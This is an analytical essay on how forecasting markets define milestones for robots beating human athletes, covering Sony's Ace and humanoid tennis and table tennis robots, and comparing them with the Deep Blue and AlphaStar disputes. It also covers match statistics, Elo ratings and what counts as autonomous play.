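On a related question, Metaculus users gave a 55% chance that RoboCup would announce a win over professional players before 2050. This fits the date forecast fairly well, since a straight line between its median and later quartile gives about a 59% chance of a win before 2050, and the RoboCup question also requires an announcement. The agreement doesn't make either forecast more reliable, because the same people may have answered both questions.

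More people have forecast a much easier football milestone. Metaculus' *Will an anthropomorphic robot with artificial intelligence win in a football (soccer)* is about a robot beating a professional in a penalty shootout before 2035. A shootout has no teammates, passing or tackling, and the ball starts from a standstill. Robots were already taking penalties against one another at RoboCup in 2006. The forecast stood at 55% on 10 September 2026, with 39 forecasters.

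The forecast had been higher in March 2025, at 75% from 29 people, though Metaculus showed individual opinion ranging from 30% to 83%. It is odd that the forecast fell by 20 points over the next 18 months, because robots improved a great deal in that time. The new forecasters may have been more sceptical. Forecasters may also have noticed that nobody had announced such a shootout and that the deadline was 18 months closer, which would lower their estimate of the chance of one taking place even if they thought the robots were nearly good enough.

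### A tennis market with one trader

Manifold's question *When will a humanoid robot beat a human tennis pro* requires a humanoid to win a full singles match, over three or five sets, against someone ranked in the men's or women's top 100 at the time. Tournament records, credible sports media or the player's own social media account can confirm the result, so a private match would count.

The probabilities are much less useful than the terms. A copy from 9 May 2026 shows these:

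| Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 24% |
| Before 2028 | 34% |
| Before 2029 | 50% |
| Before 2030 | 50% |
| Before 2035 | 50% |
| Before 2040 | 66% |
| Before 2045 | 76% |

Taken literally, these numbers imply a 16% chance that a humanoid first beats a top-100 player in 2028 and no chance that it first does so in the six years after that, which probably nobody believes. The market apparently had one trader and very little play money in it, so some of the numbers may be starting values that no one had corrected. With less than eight months left, the 24% chance of a win before 2027 was also far too high given what humanoids could do on a tennis court at the time.

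### Galbot's robot and Zheng Jie

The best evidence of what humanoid robots could do in tennis comes from *Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). According to Yicai Global (2026), the paper's method, LATENT, is the basis of a 1.75-metre tennis robot that the Beijing company Galbot unveiled in March 2026.

Recording a tennis player's exact movements over a whole court is hard, so the researchers recorded five amateurs making separate strokes and steps in an area of three metres by five. They trained a neural network to reproduce these fragments on a humanoid. A second network then learned by reinforcement learning, in simulation, how to combine the fragments to reach a ball and send it to a target. This network could correct the racket wrist directly, because the recordings were least accurate there. The researchers also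 kept its choices close to the recorded movements, since without this limit it reached the ball with jerky movements.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a Unitree G1, a smaller commercial humanoid, in 20 trials with a human player. The robot returned 90.9% of forehands and 77.8% of backhands into the opponent's court, which is consistent with 10 of 11 forehands and 7 of 9 backhands, or 17 of 20 balls in all. Its successful shots landed more than three metres from the target on average. The robot relied on a motion-capture system to locate the ball and itself, and the researchers acknowledge that returning balls to a target "still differs from a real two-player tennis match". *ATHLETE* (2026), a later system, learns its strokes from ordinary tennis videos instead of motion-capture recordings of players, and its robot has also rallied with people.

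On 22 August 2026, Galbot's robot played Zheng Jie at the opening of the Games. Zheng reached the Wimbledon semi-finals in 2008 and was once ranked 15th in the world, but she had retired a decade earlier, according to The Next Web's *Galbot Robots complete 100 consecutive rallies against a tennis champion*. Even if the robot had beaten her, the win would not have met Manifold's threshold.

Global Times' *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie* (2026) describes mixed doubles followed by singles. The robot returned forehands and backhands until a high, looping ball from Zheng made it lose its balance and fall on its back. It got up within seconds. Zheng then deliberately moved it around the court, and it responded with a lunge that drew cheers. Global Times also reports that the robot's serves passed 100 kilometres an hour, leaving it only fractions of a second to react. A server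 doesn't have to react to its own serve, so the figure may be for Zheng's serves.

Galbot claims that its robots achieved more than 100 "consecutive autonomous rallies", by which it presumably means consecutive shots. HK01 counted three exchanges of over 20 shots each. The Next Web points out that nobody outside the company has verified the total or the claim that no one controlled the robots remotely.

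Long exchanges like these suggest that Zheng was playing gently at least some of the time. If the 20 shots in an exchange include both players' shots, the robot had to make ten returns in a row. At the 85% success rate from the research trials, it would manage this about one time in five, and it would do so in three consecutive exchanges less than 1% of the time. Galbot had probably improved its robot since then, but Zheng could also have ended the exchanges much sooner if she had tried.

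None of these accounts gives a score. Galbot's *World's First Autonomous Humanoid Tennis Match* (2026) calls the event a "live human-robot competition", HK01 calls it an exhibition match, and Beijing Municipal Government (2026) calls it a "showcase". "Exhibition" fits best because the event showed that a humanoid can move around a court, return a former champion's shots and recover from a fall, but did not test whether it could win a game, let alone two sets.

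### Humanoid table tennis in the laboratory

Research on humanoid table tennis has gone further, partly because the robot can cover the playing area in a few steps. *HITTER* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the University of California, Berkeley, that also uses the G1. Nine cameras around the table measure the ball's position 360 times a second. A planner predicts where and when the ball will cross an imaginary vertical plane at the robot's end of the table. Half a second before the hit, the predicted position is usually off by less than the racket's radius of 7.5 centimetres. A neural network then moves the robot's 29 joints to get the racket there.

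The planner also has to work out how fast to swing. For a ball that the robot hits straight back, the required racket speed is

*s*(racket) = (*s*(out) − *C* × *s*(in)) / (1 + *C*)

Here *s*(in) and *s*(out) are the ball's speeds before and after the hit, and *C* is the fraction of the ball's speed relative to the racket that remains after the bounce. If *C* is 0.8 and the ball arrives at 5 metres per second, the racket has to move at only about 0.6 metres per second to return it at the same speed, but at about 6 metres per second to return it at 15. A robot can therefore sustain a friendly rally with a gentle push, but an attacking shot requires a swing about ten times as fast, which is much more likely to unbalance a two-legged robot.

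Su and colleagues threw 26 balls to the robot and it returned 24, or 92.3%. Its longest rally with a person was 106 shots, the best of an unstated number of attempts. Human players had to help by avoiding short balls, which it could not reach. The robot also ignored spin, and a person had to start every rally because it couldn't serve.

Other researchers have removed some of these limits. *PACE* (2025) trains one network to control both footwork and swing, and its robot can return a ball travelling at 6 metres per second within half a second. *SMASH* (2026) uses cameras on the robot itself, which allowed the robot to play outdoors. But even 6 metres per second is less than a third of the speed of the fastest shots Ace faces.

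Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Hitter to Player*, separate hitting a ball to a chosen spot from choosing the spot. They first trained a simulated G1 to hit balls to given targets, then improved its strokes in rallies against a copy of itself. They then kept the strokes fixed and trained a second network to pick one of nine landing areas for each shot, rewarding it mainly for winning points. In simulation, 99.2% of the robot's returns landed legally, and 94.3% of those landed within 30 centimetres of the target.

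The researchers played the trained strategy against simpler ones in simulation, where all players had the same strokes and differed only in how they chose targets. The trained strategy won 89% of points against a player that always aimed at the centre of the table, 82% against one that aimed at random and 73% against one that always aimed as far from its opponent as possible. HITTER's planner always aims at the centre. If the simulation is right, a robot that does this would win only about one point in nine against an equally skilful robot that chose its targets well. Rally length is therefore a poor guide to how a robot would do in a contest.

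Dong and colleagues also tested the complete system on a real G1 in three games to 11 against a recreational player. The robot won 11–4, 11–6 and 11–9, taking 33 of the 52 points, but three games against one opponent are a small sample. If the researchers list the games in the order they were played, the human did better each time, perhaps by learning where the robot was weak. The robot used external cameras to track the ball and the player, and its model of the ball's flight left out spin. The result is closer to the standard of DeepMind's 2024 arm, which could beat beginners, than to Ace's.

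### Table tennis at the Beijing Games

Table tennis was a new event at the 2026 Games. *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG* (Zhang, 2026) lists 12 teams, though Beijing News (2026) gives 16. All the teams used the same robot, the Expedition A3 made by the Chinese company AgiBot, so the results depended mostly on their software. The robot is 1.73 metres tall but weighs only 55 kilograms, so it can accelerate quickly.

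The robots relied on external cameras to see. Eight motion-capture cameras hung above the table and two more stood near the net, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026). An organiser told Zhang that no one controlled the robots remotely and that a robot might have only 0.3 seconds to predict the ball's path, choose a shot and swing.

A joint team from Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence beat the University of Hong Kong 11–0 and 11–7 in the final, according to *PKU-BAAI Team Crowned Champions at World Humanoid Robot Games* (Lee, 2026). This was a proper contest, but only between robots, like the championship that Toughy won in the 1980s.

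The winners had started in 2024 with a robot arm on a rail, much like DeepMind's, and a team member told Beijing News that transferring the software to a humanoid took only about ten days in April 2026. That suggests progress with arms can carry over to humanoids quickly. Still, a humanoid may not soon play as well as Ace, because its body limits what it can do. Ping Luo, who leads the HKU team, told Zhang that balls landing close to the net are among the hardest, since a robot that stretches too far may hit the table or fall. Sony solved this problem for Ace with a base that carries the arm out over the table. Luo also said that some teams' robots hardly moved their legs.

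An Expedition A3 rallied with Ding Ning, an Olympic table tennis champion, at the opening ceremony three days before the final. AgiBot told Global Times that the robot ran SpikePingpong, the Peking University team's software. HKU (2026) and United Daily News (2026) credit HKU's system instead, and Luo's detailed account of the rally makes their version more likely.

Ding missed a few balls and explained that the ball was less smooth than she was used to because it had dots on it for the cameras to track. HK01 ran a headline saying that the robot was no worse than a table tennis champion. Luo's team stood to gain from that comparison, but Luo told Beijing News that Ding was feeding balls to the robot to make the rally last. The commentators counted 20 exchanges.

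## Who counts as a champion, and how many wins are enough

No developer has reported a robot's win over an Olympic champion at table tennis. Ding Ning, an Olympic champion, rallied with a robot in Beijing, but only in an exhibition. On 9 May 2026, Manifold's play-money market *Will an autonomous robot beat an Olympic champion at table tennis* showed a 24% chance of such a win before 2028, apparently based on 12 traders. That probability may have risen since, because a month later Sony published results in which its robot Ace won every match against Miu Hirano, who has two Olympic silver medals.

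The question resolves Yes if a robot defeats "an active (non-retired) athlete who has won an Olympic gold medal" in "a standard match", or if it is "officially recognized" as having beaten an Olympic champion in a documented, competitive match. The match must follow the rules of the International Table Tennis Federation (ITTF) "or similar professional standards", and no human may operate the robot remotely. According to a note at the end, an AI wrote the description.

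### Loose terms in the question

A "standard match" has no single length. Competitive matches are best of five or seven games, with best of three an option for social games, according to USA Table Tennis' *Basic Rules of Table Tennis*. Olympic singles matches are best of seven and matches in the team event are best of five, according to NBC Olympics' *China competes against Japan in table tennis*. All of Ace's matches against professionals in 2026 were best of three. If Ace beat a gold medallist two games to none, Sony could point out that umpires had enforced official rules, but a sceptical trader could reply that the champion would have to lose four games to lose an Olympic singles match.

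Accounts also differ on which rules Ace plays under. Sony AI's *Ace Research Project* cites ITTF rules, but Nature Asia reports that the April 2025 matches followed the rules of the Japanese professional league. Four of the 53 games Sony lists for 2026 ended 11–10, although ITTF rules require a two-point lead to win. One of the four was in Ace's only match win over Fumiya Igarashi.

The missing two-point rule makes little difference to who wins. At 10–10, a player who wins 55% of points has a 55% chance of taking the game if it ends on the next point, and a 60% chance if it continues until someone leads by two. But a trader who had bet on No could cite the missing rule to dispute the result. The serving rule is a bigger problem, because players must toss the ball from a flat palm, and Ace, which has no palm, tosses it from a cup. A question that required compliance with every ITTF rule could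 therefore never resolve Yes for a robot of this design. The phrase "similar professional standards" is useful if it allows for such differences, but someone has to decide what counts as similar.

The official recognition option doesn't say which body must recognize the win. The ITTF would be the obvious one, but Guinness World Records has already certified Omron's Forpheus as a table tennis tutor and might certify a win as well. This option also leaves out the word "active", so beating a retired champion such as Ding would count. Global Times reported that the robot she rallied with "competed free of remote controls". If an official at the Games had declared the robot the winner, a trader disputing the result would have had to argue that the match wasn't "competitive" because Ding was feeding the robot balls.

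News reports would not reliably settle a dispute over who counts as a champion or how many wins are enough. El Món's *El fin de la supremacía humana en el deporte* has a headline calling a robot unbeatable in professional table tennis, but the article is about DeepMind's robot, which lost to every advanced amateur it played. Walia (2026), in *Table tennis robot defeats some of world’s best players*, describes Ace's three wins over elite players, none of whom was a professional.

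Ordinary sports bets have rules for disruptions that Manifold's question doesn't cover. Struct lists a contract on a May 2026 match between Hina Hayata and Wang Manyu. It had attracted only $187 in trades, but it specified what would happen if the match was cancelled, started more than a week late, or ended early because a player withdrew. Manifold's traders have no such guidance for a champion who twists an ankle while leading or a robot that breaks down.

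### Ace's record against six thresholds

The table applies six human thresholds to Ace's published results up to April 2026. Under the lenient reading, women's rankings, a player's best past ranking, team medals and matches without outside umpires all count. Under the strict reading, only men, current rankings, singles medals and matches with outside umpires count. Each Yes is listed with the earliest win that clearly qualifies.

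| Human threshold | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| A professional | Yes (Taira, December 2025) | Yes (Ryuzaki, 25 March 2026) |
| A ranked professional | Yes (Nagao, 17 February 2026) | Yes (Igarashi, 25 March 2026) |
| A top-50 player | Yes (Shiomi, 26 February 2026) | No |
| An Olympic medallist | Yes (Hirano, 21 April 2026) | No |
| An Olympic champion | No | No |
| The world number one | No | No |

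Sony AI describes the seven professionals Ace beat in 2026 as "ranked", but three of them, Nagao, Shiomi and Ryuzaki, had no world ranking in April. All three had played in Japanese leagues that season, so they hadn't retired. If a forecasting question requires a ranking on the day of the match, the first clear win is the one over Shunsuke Okano on 18 March, not the one on 17 February. If it also requires outside umpires, the first clear wins are those over Miyuu Kihara and Igarashi on 25 March.

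For a top-50 threshold, the choice between the women's and men's lists matters most. Kihara ranked 26th and Hirano 31st among women in April 2026. The highest-ranked man Ace had beaten was 193rd, and no man it had beaten had ever ranked above 99th. Someone who wrote the question with only the men's list in mind would consider the milestone far off, even though it has already been reached if either list counts.

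Small differences in ranking can also matter. Gizmodo called Kihara a top-25 player, but Sony gave the ranking as 26th. A question with a threshold of 25 would therefore need to specify which edition of the rankings counts.

Hirano won both of her silver medals in the women's team event, in which each country enters three players. She came fifth in the singles in Paris. If Japan had won the team event in Tokyo, where it finished second to China, Ace's victories over Hirano would have been victories over an Olympic champion, and Manifold's question could have resolved Yes in 2026 with no improvement in the robot. Wang Manyu, who won team gold for China in Tokyo, would count under Manifold's wording as long as she remained active. If the question's writer meant the singles winner, the criteria should specify that.

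Athletes remain Olympic champions even after their skill declines. Someone who won gold in 2016 and now plays a few league matches a year might be easier to beat than a current top-ten player without a medal. Requiring the champion to be "active" only partly solves this, because a player can go months without competing and never announce a retirement. A forecasting question could instead require at least one official match in the previous 12 months.

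"World number one" avoids the problem of old titles if it means the player ranked first on the day of the match, which excludes former number ones such as Timo Boll. But table tennis has a men's and a women's number one, and the women's would probably be much easier for Ace to beat. A forecasting question's title may also not match its criteria. Manifold's *What is the next major competitive sport*, for example, has "top human player" in its title, but its criteria require a win over the existing world champion.

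### Seven wins, or four

Once a question has settled who the opponent is, it still has to define a win. Sony's count of seven includes every professional who lost at least one match to Ace. Of its eight professional opponents in the spring of 2026, Ace:

- won at least one match against seven
- won the first match against six, if Sony lists the matches in the order they were played
- won most of its matches against five
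- won every match against four.

Tonin Ryuzaki is one of the seven, although he won two of his three matches against Ace. Ace did beat a professional in the match he lost, but a forecaster who heard only about that match would probably guess wrongly about who would win the next one.

### Longer matches

The chance of winning a match depends on the number of games. Suppose a player has the same chance *p* of winning each game. The player can win a best-of-three match by winning the first two games, with probability *p*², or by losing one of the first two and winning the third, with probability 2*p*²(1 − *p*). The same method works for longer matches.

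| Chance of winning each game | Best of three | Best of five | Best of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 3.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 29.0% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 71.0% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 96.7% |

The length of a match makes little difference between players of similar strength. For a player who wins 60% of games, playing best of seven instead of best of three raises the chance of winning the match by only about six percentage points. Length matters more for outsiders. A robot that wins 20% of games is about three times as likely to win a best-of-three match as a best-of-seven.

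These figures assume that the chance stays the same throughout the match. But a human champion might learn the robot's weaknesses, and a best-of-seven match leaves more games to exploit them. Longer matches may therefore favour the human more than the table shows.

### Repeated attempts

The number of attempts can matter far more than the length of a match. If matches are independent, a robot with a 20% chance of winning each one has an 89% chance of winning at least one in ten (1 − 0.8^10). Even a robot with a 5% chance per match has a 40% chance of at least one win in ten. If a question requires only one win and doesn't limit attempts, a developer with a mediocre robot has a good chance of getting a Yes by playing enough matches.

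This makes Manifold's 24% hard to interpret. The same figure could reflect more doubt about Ace's ability or more doubt that the matches will take place. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Sony arranges three matches against a qualifying champion before 2028, and that Ace has a 20% chance of winning each. Ace would have a 49% chance of winning at least one if they were played, so the overall probability would be 24%. A 30% chance that the matches take place, with an 80% chance that Ace wins at least one if they do, would also give 24%.

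Some questions depend on a record over several games instead of a single win. Manifold's *Will AI beat top Magic the Gathering human player*, about a trading card game, requires a 70% win rate over at least ten games against a leading player. Ten games are better than one, but still few. An AI evenly matched with its opponent would win seven or more out of ten about 17% of the time, while an AI with a true win rate of 70% would fall short about 35% of the time. Over 40 games, the evenly matched AI would reach 70% less than 1% of the time.

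Manifold's *Will an autonomous humanoid robot consistently defeat top tennis players by 2040?* requires a robot that can "reliably win". Requiring consistency is sensible, but "reliably" could mean winning six matches out of ten or 19 out of 20.

### What a few results can establish

Ace won three of its five matches against elite players in April 2025. The exact 95% interval for its underlying win rate runs from about 15% to 95%. A robot with a 15% chance of winning each match would win three or more out of five about 2.5% of the time, and one with a 95% chance would win three or fewer about equally often. Five matches are therefore too few to tell whether Ace usually loses to elite players or nearly always beats them.

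The 2026 matches are more informative. Sony's published scores and win rates imply that Ace won 17 of 24 matches against professionals, including 13 of 14 against women and 4 of 10 against men. The same method gives an interval of 66% to nearly 100% against women and 12% to 74% against men. Ace was therefore very probably better than a typical woman in the group, but it could have been better or worse than a typical man. These intervals treat each match as an independent trial against an average opponent. Several matches against the same person on one day provide less information than independent trials, so the true uncertainty is larger.

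Five straight match wins would be reasonable evidence that a robot is better than a particular champion, since an equally skilled robot would win all five only about 3% of the time. But a champion is unlikely to agree to five best-of-seven matches, and most laboratories would have little reason to ask for them after winning the first.

### What the score leaves out

The scores don't show how much Ace gained from being new to its opponents. Hirano said that, against a person, she can guess where the opponent will wait after one serve and put the next one somewhere else, but she couldn't do this with Ace. Part of her difficulty was that a robot doesn't get discouraged or nervous, which more practice wouldn't change. But practice might have helped her predict its responses, as it seems to have helped Takenaka.

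The scores contain only weak signs of such learning. If Sony lists matches in the order of play, Ace won seven of the nine opening matches in its sessions and ten of the 15 later ones, a small drop that could easily be chance. Ryuzaki lost his first match 11–3, 11–2 and then won the next two, but Igarashi won his first and lost his second. A better test would let a professional practice against Ace for a month before the match.

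The players also had less at stake than in a tournament. Sony thanked them because they "volunteered their time", which suggests that it offered no prize. Victas, a table tennis equipment maker and Sony's partner in the project, recruited players for it. Lee Sedol, by contrast, played AlphaGo for $1 million in front of the world's press. According to Fortune (2026), Dürr said that Sony had built its court to give the athletes a "level playing field". The court made the physical conditions fair, but it didn't give professionals the same reason to fight for every point as a league match does. Some may have tried just as hard out of pride, particularly with cameras running.

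Ace has also played matches whose results Sony hasn't published. *Ace Research Project* lists a coach, Yamato Kawamata, who has played against Ace since late 2023, and an elite player, Miyu Sasaki, who has returned for multiple matches since April 2025. Practice matches don't belong in a championship record, but if a developer later publishes one as a milestone, forecasters need to know how many others were played.

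A developer who can decide when to stop can also usually publish a winning record against an equally good opponent, by ending the session as soon as the robot leads. If the developer may stop after any match, up to a maximum of ten, an evenly matched robot will be ahead at some point in about 75% of sessions. Even a robot with a 40% chance of winning each match will be ahead at some point in 59% of them.

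Nothing suggests that Sony did this, and it published all three of Ace's losses to Daito Ono. But Ace's sessions with professionals ranged from two to four matches, with no stated reason for the difference. AlphaGo's match against Lee avoided the problem because the two sides had agreed on five games and played them all.

### Ratings instead of a single win

A rating system can make use of every game, including the losses. In the Elo system, devised for chess, each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers gives each one's expected share of wins. If a robot is rated *A* and its opponent *B*, the robot's expected score in a game is

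*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

A robot rated 200 points below its opponent should win about 24% of their games. After each game, its rating changes by *K*(*S* − *E*), where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, *E* is the expected score (here 0.24), and *K* controls how quickly ratings change. With *K* at 20, the robot would gain about 15 points for a win and lose about 5 for a loss. A win over a higher-rated champion therefore raises the robot's rating substantially, but its losses still lower it.

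Ace's published games give a rough idea of its level. If a robot wins *w* games and loses *l* against a group of opponents of similar strength, its Elo rating should be about 400 × log₁₀(*w*/*l*) points above theirs. Ace won 27 games and lost 4 against the women, which puts it about 330 points above them. It won 10 and lost 12 against the men, which puts it about 30 points below them.

These results imply a rating gap of about 360 points between the men and women in the sample, so an average man should win about 89% of games against an average woman. Anyone with enough results from games between comparable men and women could check this. If the women won much more than 11% of these games, it would suggest that Ace's style is especially effective against women or especially weak against men, and that a single rating could not describe Ace properly.

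Ace has losses to Ono but wins over the higher-ranked Okano. In an Elo model, this pattern can only be chance or a sign that the rankings were misleading, because Elo doesn't represent how well a player's style works against a particular robot.

A useful rating would also need far more games. With 22 games against men, Ace's rating could plausibly be anywhere from 200 points below theirs to 130 above. Narrowing this to 50 points either way would take about 185 games, or more than 80 matches of the length Sony has been playing. The robot would have to stay the same throughout, since retraining it effectively makes it a new player. The opponents would need ratings on a single scale for both sexes, which the separate men's and women's world rankings don't provide. A good league player may not appear in either ranking.

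These conditions would be much easier to meet if a laboratory entered its robot in a league for a season. The league would choose the opponents and publish every result, and the players would have a reason to prepare. Until that happens, most forecasting questions will have to be resolved using a few matches that the developer arranged.

### A model criterion

A better version of Manifold's question could read:

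> This question resolves Yes if, before 1 January 2028, an autonomous robot beats a player who has won an Olympic gold medal in any table tennis event and has played an official match in the previous 12 months. The robot must win at least four games, and more games than the player, counting every game in the session. The two sides must agree on the number of games or matches beforehand, and an umpire licensed by a national association must keep score. A win that results from the player's injury does not count. The games must be played before the 2028 deadline, but the result can be published as late as 31 December 2028. A named panel will settle anything else.

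The phrase "any table tennis event" includes team gold, making Manifold's broad threshold explicit. The extra year allows for publication delays, since Sony took a year to publish the April 2025 matches. A full version would also have to define "autonomous".

The criterion counts games instead of requiring a best-of-seven match because of Ace's results against Hirano. Ace beat her 11–6, 11–3 and then 11–3, 11–7 in two best-of-three matches. In a single best-of-seven match, the same games would have been a 4–0 win. If Hirano had won a gold medal, a best-of-seven requirement would have excluded one of Ace's most convincing results because of how Sony arranged the games.

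That example also supports simple wording. Each added condition is another reason a real win might not count. If a robot did beat a champion, and each of five extra conditions had an independent 90% chance of being met, the question would resolve Yes only 59% of the time. A forecaster would have to think as hard about Sony's choice of umpires as about its robot. Simple questions are also quicker to read, which may attract more forecasters. And a writer can't anticipate every robot design or match format.

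One compromise is to start with simple wording and add details when people ask. The creator of Manifold's *Humanoid robot breaks human marathon record before 2027?* clarified in April 2025 that people could change the robot's batteries and help it up after a fall. This helped later traders, but anyone who had already bet assuming the robot must run unaided now held a bet on an easier milestone.

Simple wording is enough for a survey that asks researchers to predict the year of a robot victory, because their answers often differ by decades and the distinction between a best-of-three and a best-of-seven match hardly matters. In a prediction market with a fixed deadline, one disputed match can decide who gets paid, so stricter wording is worth the extra length.

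## What counts as autonomous play under fair conditions

Manifold's Olympic champion question defines the robot as a machine that uses AI to "autonomously control paddle movement and ball tracking in real-time, without human remote operation". This rules out a person steering the robot with a joystick, but it may still allow a coach to pick the robot's serves between points or an engineer to load different software between games.

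The definition also doesn't cover equipment, which is separate from autonomy. Autonomy depends on what people do for the machine during the contest, while parity of means depends on whether the machine has senses, strength or reach that its opponent lacks. Sony's Ace plays without an operator but sees through twelve cameras around the court. A two-legged robot that saw only through cameras in its head, and moved where an operator directed it, would have more human-like equipment but less autonomy.

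### What people can do for a robot

A robot can control all its own joints while a person directs it. The remote-controlled runners in Beijing kept themselves upright while operators steered them, so they might qualify under a clause that required only that "AI controls the robot's movements". A better clause would specify which decisions people may not make, such as where the robot goes, how fast it moves and which shot it plays.

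Human help with tactics is easier to overlook. Ace's software picks a skill for each shot. Rallies are too fast for a person to do this, but a coach at a keyboard could choose each serve. The coach could also notice an opponent's weak backhand and tell the software to aim there more often. The robot would still track the ball and swing by itself, so the win might satisfy Manifold's definition even though a person had found the winning tactic. Nothing in Sony's account suggests that anyone did this for Ace.

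International rules have let coaches advise players between points since 2016, so a ban on advising the robot is stricter than the rule for its human opponent. The ban still makes sense if the match is meant to test what a machine can do, because with coaching the result would partly reflect the coach's skill.

Players also get a one-minute break between games, according to NBC Olympics. That is enough time to load a different neural network, though far too little to retrain one. In April 2025 Ace had a bank of networks, and an engineer could in principle have switched to a different selection of them after a bad game.

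Retraining between matches is much less troubling, since people practise between matches too. Sony AI credits Victas, its table tennis partner, with data analysis and "strategic insights", the sort of help a national team's analysts give their players. A forecaster still needs to know when the developer last changed the robot, because a win by the June version is poor evidence of how good the March version was.

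A clause that bans changes to the software should cover only changes that people make. DeepMind's table tennis arm adjusted its preference for each skill during a match without anyone's help, much as a person learns which shots are working. A ban on all changes would wrongly rule this out.

Robots may also need help with balls, batteries and falls. Whether this matters depends on what the contest is meant to test. An operator moved Deep Blue's pieces, and nobody minded, because moving a piece takes no skill at chess. Fetching a ball takes no skill at table tennis either, so Ace's automatic feeder is harmless. Serving does take skill, and DeepMind's arm did not serve. A half-marathon tests endurance and balance, so a fresh battery or a lift after a fall helps the robot with what is being tested.

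Preparation time can also be a form of help. Mukai and colleagues describe a tablet that shows Ace's opponent whether the robot is still preparing or ready to play. Unlimited preparation time would let engineers work on the robot, so the normal limits on delay should apply to both sides.

### Deep Blue between games

Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ in a six-game match played over nine days in 1997. The rules let IBM's team of programmers and chess experts, including the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, modify the program between games. The team said it used this time to fix weaknesses that earlier games had exposed. Kasparov could also consult his advisers between games.

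Kasparov had a more serious complaint about the second game. Deep Blue passed up a chance to win material and made a quiet positional move that seemed to him unlike a computer's. He suspected that a strong player had intervened and asked for the machine's logs. IBM denied any intervention and refused to hand over the logs at the time, but later published them. No evidence of cheating has emerged.

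IBM's overnight changes to Deep Blue were legal and openly acknowledged, but human help during a game would have been cheating. If a forecasting question asked only whether a computer "autonomously" beat the world champion, traders would argue over whether the changes were allowed and whether anyone had helped during play. The question therefore needs a clause on when people may change the software, and an agreement before play starts that someone outside the company will hold the logs. IBM declined a rematch and retired the machine, so nobody could resolve the doubt by playing again.

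How much time a rule allowing changes "between games" gives a team depends on the sport. IBM had at least a night between chess games, while Sony would have a minute between table tennis games.

### AlphaStar's camera view and action rate

The dispute over AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the computer game StarCraft II, was about whether the program and its human opponents had equal means of playing. Players build bases and command armies in real time. A person sees only part of the map at once and has to keep moving the view, which takes time and attention.

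In January 2019 DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, each by five games to none. The program received information about everything its units could see across the whole map at once, so it did not need to move a camera.

DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than its opponents. Critics replied that the average hid bursts of very fast, very precise actions during battles, and that many of a professional's clicks are redundant. An average can hide such bursts, since a program that acts at 1,000 actions a minute for ten seconds and at 136 a minute for the next fifty still averages 280.

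Komincz then won a live game that month against a version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera. His win doesn't show how much the full view had helped AlphaStar, because DeepMind had trained the new version for only about a week.

Later that year, DeepMind set tighter limits in consultation with Wünsch. AlphaStar now had to use a camera view and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. Under these conditions, it ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's public server. That is a very strong result, but a weaker one than beating the world champion.

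A cap on actions over five seconds limits bursts more effectively than an average over a whole game, but its strictness depends on what counts as an action. One of AlphaStar's actions could combine choosing a unit, giving it a command and picking a target, which the game's own counter might record as three actions. The cap works out at 264 actions a minute by DeepMind's count and as many as 792 by the game's. A clause limiting a robot's racket speed would also need to specify whether the limit applied to the peak or the average, and at which point on the racket the speed was measured.

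DeepMind also used a different version of AlphaStar in each game of the January series, so the professionals could not learn one opponent's habits as they could against a person. Such a series tests a laboratory's set of agents more than any single agent.

### Where Ace's matches depart from the rules

Ace plays a game much closer to normal table tennis than its predecessors did. According to Nature Asia, researchers often tested earlier robots with equipment that limited the ball's speed and spin. Ace can hold any standard racket approved by the International Table Tennis Federation (ITTF).

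Mukai and colleagues list two departures from ITTF rules, both for safety. Players may not enter the opponent's side of the court, and the two sides do not change ends. The first restriction rarely matters, but a ball with heavy backspin can bounce back over the net, and a player would normally be free to go after it. Changing ends evens out differences in lighting and background, but Ace always plays from the end where Sony installed it.

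Ace's serve also needs an exemption because the robot has no free hand. The ITTF's 2025 rules, as summarised by Hong Kong's Education Bureau, require players to toss the ball from the free hand, almost straight up and without spin, so that it rises at least 16 centimetres. Mukai and colleagues rely on an exception that lets a referee permit one-handed serves by players who cannot use both hands because of a physical disability.

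A referee could extend the exception for players with disabilities to Ace and treat its serve as legal, even if a forecasting question required ITTF rules. The comparison with disability is a little strained, because Sony chose to build a robot with one arm. But the exception shows that a serve can be fair under the sport's rules without a second hand. An umpire can still check that the ball rises far enough and leaves the cup without spin.

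The games that ended 11–10 are harder to explain under ITTF rules. The rules of the Japanese professional league, which Nature Asia says were used in April 2025, may explain them. That league, the T.League, has its own competition rules, set out in a separate part of its collected regulations (*規約・規程集*, 2021). A match can therefore follow "official competition rules", the phrase Sony AI uses for the 2026 results, without following the ITTF's.

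At least one professional league, India's Ultimate Table Tennis, decides a game that reaches 10–10 with a single "Golden Point". A similar rule in Japan would explain Sony's scores, but its use there is an inference from the scores and Nature Asia's description. Sony could settle the question by naming the rulebook and edition it used.

A deciding point at 10–10 changes the game equally for both players, but the one-handed serve is an allowance for the machine alone. A clause that treats every departure from ITTF rules as equally serious would not distinguish between them.

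### Whether outside cameras make the contest unequal

John Billingsley, who started the robot ping-pong contests of the 1980s, objects to Ace's equipment. He told O'Brien that he did not want to belittle the achievement, but that Sony had "gone at the task mob-handed, and used sledgehammer techniques". He thinks Ace's all-seeing vision leaves a person with two eyes little chance.

His own contest used a much narrower table than the human game does, but that helped both players, since both were machines.

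Ace's cameras give it a large advantage. In TechSpot's *Sony AI builds a table tennis robot that reacts faster than humans*, project leader Peter Dürr says they capture motion that would be "a blur to the human eye". Ace also responds far sooner than a person can. The delays in its cameras, network and arm add up to roughly 16 milliseconds. A ball moving at 20 metres per second travels about 30 centimetres in that time. The same ball would travel 4.4 metres, well over the length of the table, in the 220 milliseconds that expert drone pilots take to respond on average.

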